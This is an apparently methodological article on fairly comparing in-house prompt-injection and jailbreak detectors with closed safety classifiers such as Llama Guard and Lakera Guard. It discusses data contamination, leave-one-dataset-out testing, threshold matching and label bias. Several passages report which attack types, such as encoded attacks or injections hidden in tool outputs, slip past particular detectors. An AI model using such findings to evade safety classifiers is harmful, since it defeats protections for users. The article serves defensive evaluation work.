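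Suppose the closed classifier catches 390 of the 500 harmful prompts, or 78%, and the in-house detector catches 400, or 80%. The vendor trained on 100 of the prompts but labelled 40 of them benign, and the classifier learned all 100 labels. It therefore catches 60 of the prompts it trained on and 330 of the other 400, or 82.5%. If the in-house detector also catches 80% of those 400, it trails by 2.5 points on the unseen prompts despite leading by two points on the full test set.

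This reversal happens only if the classifier memorised labels for particular prompts. If it learned a general rule that direct requests are not injections, it would pass new direct requests too, and its score on seen prompts would not be misleadingly low. The two classifiers would then be enforcing different policies, which is a problem with the labels, not with overlap. Scoring a classifier under several policies is one way to investigate this. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) does so for image classifiers, because most developers train and test theirs under a single definition of harm.

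Memorised labels don't always override what a model can work out for itself. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested models on choosing the right dictionary sense of a word, using a public benchmark with newly corrected labels. A model that was repeating the old labels should have lost accuracy on the 211 items whose labels changed. Instead, the corrections turned 190 of GPT-5.5's answers on those items from wrong to right, and only 5 from right to wrong. That is encouraging for the premise, but vendors fine-tune safety classifiers directly on labels, which may cause stronger memorisation than training on web text that contains them.

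Copies of the same prompt with conflicting labels can also make a classifier worse. Goehausen and Sousa found such conflicts when they combined benchmarks, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* warns of noisy labels on the harder levels of a repackaged set of attacks from HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking competition. Classifiers are usually trained to minimise log loss. If a prompt occurs *n* times in the training data, *k* times with the label "harmful", the score that minimises log loss on those copies is *k*/*n*. One copy with each label therefore pulls the score towards 0.5, and a classifier that would have given the prompt 0.9 based on similar attacks may now let it through.

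Indirect evidence suggests that a few wrong labels can matter. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) placed wrongly labelled examples in a classifier's prompt, alongside the text to classify. On a set of bank customers' queries, accuracy fell from 92% with no planted errors to 74% with one and 24% with three. Examples in a prompt have a more immediate influence than examples in training data, so these results show the direction of the effect but are a poor guide to its size.

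If a vendor trains on a list that contains only harmful requests, exposure can also make the classifier more likely to flag any text in that style, harmful or benign. If this raised its sensitivity from 80% to 88% and its false-positive rate from 2% to 5%, F1 would rise from 0.88 to 0.91 on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, but fall from 0.77 to 0.69 on one with 7% harmful prompts, like ToxicChat. Specificity would fall on both. Whether exposure helps the classifier therefore depends on the score used, and the premise that it does is safest for sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate. Matching the in-house detector to the closed classifier's false-positive rate, as in the running example, removes much of this problem, provided that overlap has not distorted the rate itself.

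Forgetting is less of a threat because it mostly shrinks the closed classifier's advantage without making it a disadvantage. Bordt and colleagues exposed the language model OLMo-7B to benchmark questions four times, which raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. Completing 13% of its remaining training then removed 87% of that gain. In smaller models, training on enough new text removed even the effect of 144 repetitions.

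A contaminated model's advantage can return after it has faded. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of a mathematics and a coding benchmark near the start of a long training run. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. They then trained both sets of models on the benchmarks' official training splits, which contained no test items, and the contaminated models pulled ahead again, by more than two points in nearly every case. Yang and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on other examples removed the advantage, so it may matter how closely the later training resembles the benchmark. This result is unwelcome for safety classifiers because vendors routinely fine-tune a general model on public safety data.

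One experiment comes closer to a reversal. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics benchmark's test set. After fine-tuning on the benchmark's training split, models trained on fewer than ten copies got better at predicting the test solutions, and those trained on more got worse. They attribute the decline to the heavily exposed models forgetting solutions faster than they learned to solve problems. But they compared each model with its own earlier state, so the result doesn't show that exposure left any model worse off than a clean one. The heavily exposed models could have lost much of their unfair advantage and still kept some of it.

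Of these possibilities, contrary labels in the closed classifier's training data are the main threat to an in-house win at a matched false-positive rate. To overturn a lead of 40 prompts, exposure must have made the closed classifier miss at least 40 prompts it would otherwise have caught. An evaluator can take the prompts that only the in-house detector caught and search public datasets for copies labelled benign. Finding 50 would be a reason to withdraw the claim that the in-house detector won. A reversal would be much less likely if the search found only two, though the evaluator could not check the vendor's private labels.

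### Does a win on one benchmark carry over to others?

Even if all three premises hold, a win for the in-house detector supports a claim about only one kind of prompt, under one set of labels and at one false-positive rate. The ranking of classifiers can change from one test to another even when there is no overlap between training and test data.

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined nine public safety datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo and relabelled all 32,460 items under a common set of categories. They fine-tuned several guardrails on material from seven of the datasets. On held-out items from those seven, Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 score of 91% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had 90%. On the other two datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, Qwen3Guard scored 37% and Llama Guard 66%. F1 depends on how common harmful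 items are, so the size of each drop means little, but the two models can be compared with each other because they had the same fine-tuning data and the same test items. A developer who tested only on the seven familiar datasets would not have seen the large gap between them.

Gate's results also vary. It ranked first on eight of the benchmarks that Goehausen and Sousa used, but fifth on HarmBench and seventh on BIPIA.

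Testing on more benchmarks helps only if the evaluator counts the losses. An evaluator who relies on the asymmetry argument may be tempted to count every win as proof and set aside every loss as possible overlap. Suppose the two classifiers are equally good and neither was trained on any test items. Over 16 benchmarks, the in-house detector would narrowly win about eight by chance, and its developer could report that it was better on eight and that the other eight were undecided. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the benchmarks in advance, reporting a breakdown point for each loss, and claiming general superiority only if the results across the whole set support it.

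## Does the in-house detector have an unfair advantage of its own?

The in-house detector's developers have its training data, so they can check that it did not train on the test items. But it can still benefit from training on other items in the same dataset, which often come from the same source and templates as the test items. If the closed classifier has not had that training, the in-house detector has a same-source advantage in the comparison, even though no test item has leaked.

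### Training and testing on the same dataset

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built a dataset of 5,441 prompts, mostly by inserting harmless or malicious instructions into templates, and fine-tuned a small language model to tell the harmless prompts from the malicious ones. The classifier correctly labelled every prompt in a random tenth of the training pool that Akhi had set aside for testing, but about 70% of those prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a harder test with new documents, new attack wordings and three types of attack missing from the training data, including attacks disguised by an encoding.

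ProtectAI v2, a public detector that had not trained on Akhi's dataset, scored 93.6% on the harder test. But which detector did better depended on the type of attack. On two types that Akhi's classifier had trained on, Akhi's classifier caught every attack, while ProtectAI v2 caught 79% and 81%. On disguised attacks, ProtectAI v2 caught all 300, while Akhi's classifier caught only 18%. A developer who tested only on types in the training data would have preferred Akhi's classifier. Very few training examples were enough to create this advantage. Adding 24 examples of two missing types to the training data raised accuracy on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%.

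The same advantage appears in a widely used detector, PIGuard, one of 15 public prompt-injection detectors that Liu (2026) tested in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. PIGuard's training data includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. BIPIA's creators divided its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found none of the test half in PIGuard's data. PIGuard still caught 95.1% of the test-half attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best result of the 15. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the outputs of an AI agent's tools, it caught 2.1% and came thirteenth. However, 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails also appeared in PIGuard's training data, so the two halves of the benchmark were not completely separate.

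Liu also tested PIGuard, which had trained on 53 of the 62 attacks in another benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. Liu hid all 62 in product names returned by a shop's database. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing attacks it hadn't. With only nine unfamiliar attacks, this difference means little, but there is no sign that the earlier training helped. A closed classifier that trained on a bare list of attacks might likewise gain little on a benchmark that hides them in documents.

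### Leaving out a whole dataset

Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) removes most of the same-source advantage. The developer trains the detector on every dataset but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each dataset has been left out once. Fomin (2026) used this method in *When Benchmarks Lie* to measure how much ordinary testing overstates the performance of linear probes.

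Fomin collected 18 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and benign text, with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The classifier was a logistic regression on a language model's activations at the last token of the user's message. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 rounds of leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. For comparison, Fomin ran five-fold cross-validation on the shuffled samples, so every dataset supplied both training and test samples.

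With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. This means the chance that a random benign prompt would score higher than a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Using the official test splits that six of the datasets provide gave an AUC of 0.997, so conventional test splits did not correct the inflated estimate. The gap between cross-validation and LODO was similar or larger for the other models.

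| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC under LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation makes the four models look equally good, but their LODO scores differ by up to nine points. The LODO scores may be slightly too high, because Fomin used LODO accuracy to help choose which layer of each model to read.

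Gaps on individual datasets varied more. On the six with official test splits, the Llama probe's accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points higher on the test split than under LODO, and on four of them the difference was more than 16 points. In the reversed version of the running example, the in-house detector leads by 8 points. If it had trained on the benchmark's own training split, a same-source advantage as large as the ones on those four datasets could account for its whole lead.

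Fomin also trained a classifier to identify the dataset that each sample came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large number of features, few of them active at once. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. A probe could therefore use a prompt's source as a clue to its label, especially since 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts.

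It is less clear how much of the gap comes from such clues. Fomin identified 14 features whose usefulness depended heavily on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Removing the directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets lowered LODO accuracy by 1.75 points. Fomin concludes that the signals for source and for danger partly overlap, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

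Another part of the gap probably arises because leaving out a dataset can remove the probe's only examples of a type of attack. Unlike familiarity with a dataset's style, familiarity with a type of attack helps in deployment if real attackers use it. If the developer trains the final detector on all the datasets, it may therefore perform better in use than its LODO score suggests. This makes LODO a demanding test for the in-house detector, and a win under it more convincing.

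LODO can also be too lenient. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of harmful requests, so a probe tested on one has usually trained on the other. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. An evaluator should leave out closely related datasets together and search the remaining datasets for duplicates. Fomin's search found that 10.5% of samples had exact duplicates in other datasets, all of them benign, which could make false-positive rates look lower than they are.

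### A probe against Llama Guard

Fomin compared the Llama probe with Llama Guard 3, whose weights are public but whose training data Meta has not fully disclosed. The probe's scores came from LODO, so it had not trained on the dataset it was tested on, but Llama Guard may have trained on any of the test datasets. By the asymmetry argument, a win for the probe is therefore informative, while a loss is ambiguous because it could reflect either a weaker probe or Llama Guard's prior exposure to the data.

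With a strict threshold, the probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and Llama Guard caught 28.9%, with similar false-positive rates of 3.7% and 3.0%. When Fomin adjusted the probe's threshold to match Llama Guard's 3.0%, the probe still caught 55.6%, almost twice as many. Overlap between Llama Guard's training data and the test sets would normally have helped Llama Guard, so it can't easily explain the probe's lead. The lead also doesn't seem to depend on the probe having trained on one of the two jailbreak datasets while being tested on the other. Leaving both out of training lowered its accuracy on them only from 70.8% to 69.8%, although some of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks.

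The probe also detected more indirect prompt injections than Llama Guard (60.4% vs. 27.4% at the matched rate). This is weaker evidence that the probe is the better classifier, because Meta designed Llama Guard to recognise harmful content, and an injected instruction to forward an email may not contain any.

On harmful requests the probe lost heavily. With the strict threshold it caught 64.7% and Llama Guard 97.4%, and at the matched rate it caught 63.9%. Llama Guard may be much better at recognising such requests, which is what it was built for, or it may have trained on these ones. The breakdown point helps to weigh the two explanations. If Llama Guard catches everything it has seen, and the seen prompts are a random sample, then

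breakdown point = (97.4% − 63.9%) / (100% − 63.9%) = 93%.

Overlap would have to be almost complete to account for Llama Guard's whole lead. That is more plausible here than for most collections, because this category consists of only two public lists, the 520 requests in AdvBench and the 400 in HarmBench, and a developer could easily have copied both in full. Copying only AdvBench would not be enough. Llama Guard missed about 24 of the 920 requests, so even if all of those were in HarmBench, it caught about 376 of the 400 there, or 94%. The probe caught 43% of them, even with a more lenient threshold. Overlap can therefore explain the whole lead only if Meta trained on most of HarmBench.

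### Gate against Lakera Guard

Goehausen and Sousa's May 2026 comparison of their own detector, Gate, with Lakera Guard gives the in-house side much more help. The Gate figures are the cross-validated ones. For each of the 662 prompts in the deepset benchmark, for example, about 530 others from the same benchmark were available for training. Goehausen and Sousa did not run Lakera Guard themselves. They used figures that third parties had already published, and Lakera may have improved the service since then.

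The paper treats rivals' self-reported scores as upper bounds but makes no similar allowance for Gate's advantage. A second round of cross-validation keeps near-duplicates in the same fold, so Gate can't train on a copy of a test prompt, but it can still learn the benchmark's style. The paper also reports a leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test, but only as a diagnostic, and uses the cross-validated scores in the comparison.

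Gate is ahead on all seven benchmarks for which Lakera figures were found, but only two of these comparisons use matched false-positive rates. Two other benchmarks contain only benign prompts, so the false-positive rate is itself the result being compared. For the remaining three, Lakera's false-positive rate was not available, and Gate's was set to 1% instead.

In the two comparisons at matched false-positive rates, Gate scored an F1 of 88.7% against 82.3% on deepset, where the rate was 0.7%, and 83.9% against 80.9% on ILION-Bench, where it was 29.5%. Few customers would accept a detector that blocks 29.5% of benign inputs. Gate's LODO score on ILION-Bench also fell well below its average, which Goehausen and Sousa attribute to the benchmark's unusual role-playing prompts. Gate's three-point lead there may therefore depend on having trained on similar prompts.

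Fomin's probe beat Llama Guard on jailbreaks despite a handicap, but Gate had an advantage when it beat Lakera Guard, and nobody has corrected for it. Lakera may have had one too, if it trained on these benchmarks. Since the size of either advantage is unknown, a lead of three or six points doesn't show which detector is better on new material. Publishing Gate's LODO scores at Lakera's false-positive rates would make the comparison much more informative.

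### Why match the false-positive rates?

A detector can catch more attacks simply by flagging more prompts of every kind, so its catch rate alone can mislead. In Fomin's comparison with Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta, the probe at its default threshold caught 71.2% of jailbreaks and Prompt Guard caught 48.5%. But the probe also flagged 6.8% of benign prompts, while Prompt Guard flagged only 0.4%. With its threshold raised so that it also flagged 0.4% of benign prompts, the probe caught 20.4% of jailbreaks, fewer than Prompt Guard.

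Roughly equal false-positive rates may not be close enough for a fair comparison. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested several detectors that use a model's internal activity. One detector caught 11% of the jailbreaks in one family at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at a rate of 7.6%, because nearly all the attacks scored just below the threshold for the 5.4% rate.

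The simplest way to match false positive rates is to run both systems on the test set, count the closed classifier's false alarms, and adjust the in-house threshold until it gives the same number. In the running example, each system has 25 false alarms out of 500. But this method uses the benign test prompts twice, first to choose the threshold and then to report how well it works. The evaluator has therefore set the in-house detector's 5% false positive rate rather than measured it. On new benign prompts of the same kind, that threshold might flag anywhere from about 3% to 7%. If each extra point of false positives adds two points of sensitivity, the detector's 80% sensitivity could be about four points too high or too low. McNemar's test treats the threshold as fixed, so its result doesn't include this uncertainty.

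The problem is worse at low false-positive rates, because only a few prompts determine the threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of deepset's 399 benign prompts, or about four prompts. Gate's match with Lakera at 0.7% on the same benchmark depends on about three. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge the double use and suggest redoing the match in each bootstrap resample, a random redraw of the test set, so that the confidence interval includes the uncertainty in the threshold.

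Choosing the threshold that gives the best score on the test set is a more serious form of double use, because the error is then mostly in one direction. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024) measured this error by simulating studies that each picked the best threshold for a depression questionnaire from their own participants. On average, the studies overstated sensitivity by 6.4 points with 100 participants, 2.2 points with 500 and 1.8 points with 1,000. The error may differ for safety classifiers, but even two points would be a quarter of the lead in the running example.

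The remedy is to choose the threshold on a calibration set of separate benign prompts. The evaluator runs both systems on this set and measures the share α that the closed classifier flags. The in-house threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the in-house detector's scores on the same prompts. For example, if the closed classifier flags 50 of 1,000 prompts, the evaluator picks the threshold that 50 in-house scores exceed. The evaluator then keeps that threshold fixed and reports both systems' false-positive rates on the test set, even if they no longer match exactly. Biswas similarly sets each detector's threshold on deepset and keeps it for every other dataset.

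The calibration prompts must resemble the benign test prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to give a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, then applied them to real users' prompts from ToxicChat. A linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of those prompts, depending on the language model. On Llama-2, the probe caught an average of 95% of attacks with the threshold set on Dolly, but only 71% with one set on ToxicChat.

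Part of the reason is that the probe had trained on other Dolly prompts. It gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores, so a low threshold was enough to keep false alarms at 5%. Detectors that had not trained on Dolly also overshot, so the difference between curated and real prompts matters too. An in-house detector can therefore have a same-source advantage even when every harmful prompt is new. If the benign prompts come from a dataset it trained on, matching false-alarm rates sets its threshold too low, which makes its sensitivity look too high.

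An evaluator also has to redo the match after every retraining. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same detector five times, changing only the random seed, and the best threshold on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Shire and Kim ran outside detectors at their default thresholds, so they declined to compare F1, sensitivity or false-positive rates between the two groups. That decision was sound because the results were unmatched, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to build or buy a detector.

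### What if the closed service returns only a label?

The evaluator can still match the false-positive rates, because only one threshold has to be adjustable. A service that returns true or false has a fixed operating point, and the evaluator can adjust the in-house detector to its false-positive rate. If the service has several settings, such as the filter strengths in Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, the evaluator can run the test at each one and match the in-house detector each time.

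An AUC calculated from a classifier's output labels is usually lower than one calculated from its hidden scores, so the evaluator should not compare it with the in-house detector's AUC. Shire and Kim left Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard out of their AUC results because they had no usable graded scores for either model.

Matching false-positive rates is harder when the service rarely flags anything. If it flags none of the 500 benign prompts, the in-house detector's threshold has to be above the highest benign score, so a single odd prompt determines the threshold. The service's true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The best solution is to collect several thousand more benign prompts.

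The evaluator can also match sensitivities and compare false alarms. Suppose the closed classifier catches 440 harmful prompts and flags 25 of 500 benign ones, while the in-house detector has to flag 60 benign prompts to catch as many harmful ones. Matching the closed classifier's sensitivity then produces 35 extra false alarms per 500 benign prompts. But if the vendor trained on the harmful prompts, its classifier would catch fewer than 440 on new material, and the in-house detector is raising those extra false alarms to match an inflated sensitivity. Matching false-positive rates avoids this, provided that the vendor didn't also train on the benign prompts.

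## Can the test labels favour one of the classifiers?

Matching the false-positive rates makes the operating points comparable, but the asymmetry argument also assumes that the labels favour neither classifier. This assumption can fail even if neither classifier trained on the test set, because benchmark builders often use a commercial classifier or a large language model to select or label items. The benchmark then partly measures agreement with that system.

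Medical researchers call this incorporation bias, which arises when the result of the test being evaluated helps determine the reference standard. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of whether practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine can classify stroke patients by examining their tongues. The studies compared the tongue readings with diagnoses based on national guidelines, but those guidelines list tongue signs among their criteria. A tongue reading could therefore help produce the diagnosis it was checked against. Huang and colleagues treat the results as agreement with existing practice, not as diagnostic accuracy.

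### How much difference do copied labels make?

Suppose that two classifiers each get 85% of items right and make their errors independently. The benchmark's labels are correct on 80% of items. For the other 20%, a random selection, the builders simply copied the closed classifier's verdict. The closed classifier is bound to match those labels, so its measured accuracy is

0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 100% = 88.0%.

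The in-house detector matches a copied label only when it agrees with the closed classifier, which happens when both are right or both are wrong. The chance of that is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5%, so its measured accuracy is

0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 74.5% = 82.9%.

Copied labels have made two equally good classifiers score 5.1 points apart. Overlap between the training data and the test set changes only the closed classifier's score, but labels copied from that classifier also lower the in-house detector's score, because the detector is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with the closed classifier.

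In the running example, 40 wrong labels out of 1,000 would be enough to hide the fact that the in-house detector is better. The closed classifier caught 70 harmful prompts that the in-house detector missed. Suppose 40 of them were really benign, and the builders labelled them harmful only because the closed classifier had flagged them. With the labels corrected, each system catches 400 of 460 harmful prompts, or 87%. But the closed classifier now has 65 false alarms among 540 benign prompts, or 12%, while the in-house detector still has 25, or 5%.

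### Three problems that resemble incorporation bias

Test review bias arises when the person reading the index test already knows the result of the reference standard. For example, a radiologist who has seen the biopsy report is more likely to notice the tumour on the scan. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call this information bias and describe a study that avoided it by having two radiologists look for bladder tumours on CT images before the patients had the internal examination that served as the reference standard.

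A radiologist who knows the answer for every patient in advance is the closest medical match to a classifier that trained on labelled test items. The match isn't exact, because the classifier may have seen only some of the items and forgotten some of those.

Diagnostic review bias is the reverse problem, in which whoever determines the reference standard knows the index test's result. Pavlou and colleagues cite a comparison of Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins. Nothing in the study indicated that its doctors had read the X-rays independently, so the ultrasound results may have influenced their readings. The same can happen when an annotation tool displays a classifier's verdict next to each prompt. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call people's tendency to trust a language model's labels without checking them the "rubber-stamp effect".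 If annotators saw the closed classifier's verdict on every item and accepted it without thinking on a random fifth of the items, the two classifiers above would again score 88.0% and 82.9%.

Partial verification means that only some cases receive the reference standard. If doctors take biopsies only from patients with a positive scan, they never find the tumours that the scan missed, and the scan's sensitivity looks too high. A company creates the same problem if it sends only flagged messages to human reviewers and assumes that the rest are harmless. Suppose the benchmark builders in the running example had reviewed only the prompts that the closed classifier flagged. They would have labelled the 60 harmful prompts it missed as benign, and its measured sensitivity would have been 100%. The in-house detector would catch 370 of the remaining 440 harmful prompts, or 84%. The 30 harmful prompts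 that only the in-house detector caught would count as false alarms, raising its false-positive rate from 5% to about 10%.

A study can avoid some of these problems and still have others. In *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, Kane (2013) used QUADAS, a checklist with a separate item for each problem, to assess research on whether police officers can recognise drivers who are on drugs. The laboratory study verified every participant against the reference standard, and its researchers interpreted that standard without being influenced by the officers' opinions. But it failed the items on incorporation bias and on whether the officers formed their opinions without knowing the reference standard's result. In one of the two field studies, as many as 64% of the officers' drug predictions may have followed a confession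 by the driver.

### What if people recheck only the disagreements?

One way to clean up a benchmark is to run a classifier on it and have people re-judge the items where its verdict differs from the label. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis. It corrects labelling mistakes, but not those where the classifier gave the same wrong answer.

Suppose the original labels are wrong on 5% of items, independently of the errors of two classifiers that are again 85% accurate. Each classifier scores 81.5% against these labels. The builders then correctly re-judge every item on which the closed classifier disagrees with the label. The only wrong labels left are on the 0.75% of items where the original annotators and the closed classifier made the same mistake, and the closed classifier is marked correct on all of them. It now scores 85.8%, and the in-house detector scores 84.5%.

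The 1.3-point gap is small, but this calculation assumes perfect reviewers and independent errors. The gap would be larger if the reviewers could see the closed classifier's output and often deferred to it, or if that classifier often made the same mistakes as the original annotators.

### Where did four public benchmarks get their labels?

All the labels in *RealToxicityPrompts* come from Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, so testing Perspective on this dataset would compare it with itself. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the dataset from 100,000 sentences of web text, 25,000 from each of four ranges of Perspective's toxicity score. They cut each sentence in half to make a prompt, and labelled the prompt toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5. They wanted to see whether language models would continue such prompts with toxic text, and automatic labels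 were reasonable for that purpose.

Three of the researchers also judged 100 documents from the same source by hand, and agreed with Perspective 88% of the time. On documents like those, a classifier that always matched the human judgements would score about 88% against Perspective's labels, and Perspective would score 100%. The difference may be greater on the dataset itself, which contains a much larger share of toxic and borderline sentences than the source.

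Perspective would keep its perfect score only until Google changed the service. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports results both with the published scores for these prompts and after rescoring them. Labels also depend on which classifier supplies them. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation service and Detoxify, an open model, gave substantially different results on the same chatbot conversations.

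Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected prompts from real users of a chatbot for *ToxicChat*, and used Perspective to help decide which ones people would label. In the first stage, they treated 4,668 of 7,599 prompts as non-toxic without human review because Perspective had scored them below about 0.04, a practice known as partial verification. In a trial, only one of 48 toxic prompts fell below that cut-off, though with so few prompts the true share could be as high as 11%. If an evaluator uses the whole dataset, a classifier that flags one of the overlooked toxic prompts is counted as raising a false alarm.

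Lin and colleagues avoided most of this problem by scoring the classifiers only on the prompts that people had labelled. The filter did not give Perspective a high score on those prompts either. Perspective caught 2.7% of toxic prompts at its recommended threshold, while OpenAI's service caught 11.7%.

They also used GPT-4 to search for toxic prompts among those the annotators had labelled non-toxic. This is discrepant analysis in one direction. It could add toxic labels only to prompts that GPT-4 had flagged, so it would favour GPT-4 in a later comparison on the same data.

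GPT-4 had a similar role in WildGuardMix. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to judge each of the 1,725 prompt-response pairs in the test portion and used the majority vote as the label. They then ran GPT-4 on the same pairs and inspected those where it disagreed with the annotators.

GPT-4 was also one of the systems the paper compared with its own classifier, WildGuard. On harmful prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 88.9% and GPT-4 had 87.9%. GPT-4 led on recognising refusals, by 92.4% to 88.6%. The recheck could only have helped GPT-4, so it can't explain WildGuard's narrow win on prompts, but it makes GPT-4's lead on refusals a little less convincing. WildGuard may have benefited too, because GPT-4 labelled and filtered part of WildGuard's training data.

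Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, built the original Aegis dataset by taking prompts from a public dataset, generating responses with the language model Mistral, and having at least three human annotators label each conversation. The next version of the dataset used language models in the labelling.

### What if the labels come from a relative of the classifier?

The Aegis annotators had labelled whole conversations, so a conversation could be labelled "unsafe" even if the model had refused the user's harmful request. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, needed separate labels for the responses. If people had judged a conversation safe, its response kept that label. Otherwise, a majority vote of three open language models determined whether the response was labelled harmful.

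Training a guardrail on the jury's labels, instead of giving each response its conversation's label, raised F1 on WildGuardMix's test responses from 0.51 to 0.75. But the developers had chosen the jury's members and instructions by how closely the verdicts correlated with WildGuard's, and they then tested WildGuard and other outside classifiers on the resulting benchmark.

| Classifier | F1 on prompts (labels from people) | F1 on responses (many labels from the jury) |
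|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.819 | 0.835 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.773 | 0.657 |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 0.768 | 0.674 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.378 | 0.474 |

WildGuard leads the next-best outside classifier by 0.05 on prompts and by 0.16 on responses. We would expect a larger lead on responses if the jury shared WildGuard's judgements, but the lead doesn't prove that it did. WildGuard may simply be better at judging responses, especially refusals, which its developers trained it to recognise.

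Experiments on language models that grade other models' writing show that this kind of relationship can matter. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students' answers against one another on two benchmarks.

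The preference leakage score measures how much judges favour their own students. For each student, it calculates the percentage by which the win rate from the related judge exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates. It then averages the results for the two students. If each student won 60% of the time with its own judge and 40% with the other, the score would be 20%. With Mistral-7B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as the original teachers, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

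| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers to different prompts | 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The bias also grew with the share of the student's training data that came from the related model. But it was small or absent between GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, where the score was −0.1% with one student model and 1.7% with another. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, so deliberate favouritism is an unlikely explanation. Style seems to explain part of the bias, because the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when Li and colleagues rewrote the answers to remove stylistic cues.

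These percentages don't apply to safety classifiers, which return a verdict and have no writing style to recognise. A classifier could instead learn which content its teacher model labels harmful. If GPT-4 labelled both a vendor's training data and the benchmark, the vendor's classifier would be marked correct when it repeated GPT-4's mistakes. An in-house detector could benefit in the same way. One trained on WildGuardMix, for example, would learn from data that GPT-4 filtered and from 1,888 real user prompts labelled by OpenAI's moderation service.

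The effect can be large when the same system supplies both the answers and the labels. Dietz and colleagues studied search systems that used a language-model grader called Umbrela to reorder their results. People agreed that the reordering helped, but Umbrela's labels were less reliable for comparing the reordered systems. They conflicted with human labels about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on Umbrela's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human labels.

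### What can blind human labels fix?

People should label the items without seeing any classifier's output, to prevent incorporation bias and diagnostic review bias. They should label either every item or a random sample, to avoid partial verification.

Finding the difference between two classifiers' accuracy takes fewer human judgments. As in McNemar's test, only the items on which the classifiers disagree affect the difference, so people need to judge only those, whatever the original label. In the running example, these are the 100 disagreements on harmful prompts and at most 50 on benign ones. Unlike discrepant analysis, which selects items by one classifier's disagreements with the labels, this method treats both classifiers alike. To estimate either classifier's sensitivity, people would also have to judge a random sample of the remaining items.

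Blind labelling doesn't help if the annotators and a classifier tend to miss the same things. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image, or the reviewers could not establish what it was. Many of these lesions don't show up on ordinary dental X-rays, so the person and the AI system both miss them, even if neither has seen the other's answer.

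One commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3% in a study that compared it with people reading the same X-rays, but 47.9% in a study that compared it with blinded specialists reading three-dimensional scans. The reference standard may not account for the whole difference, because the studies also differed in other ways and the one with the higher figure covered only 60 teeth.

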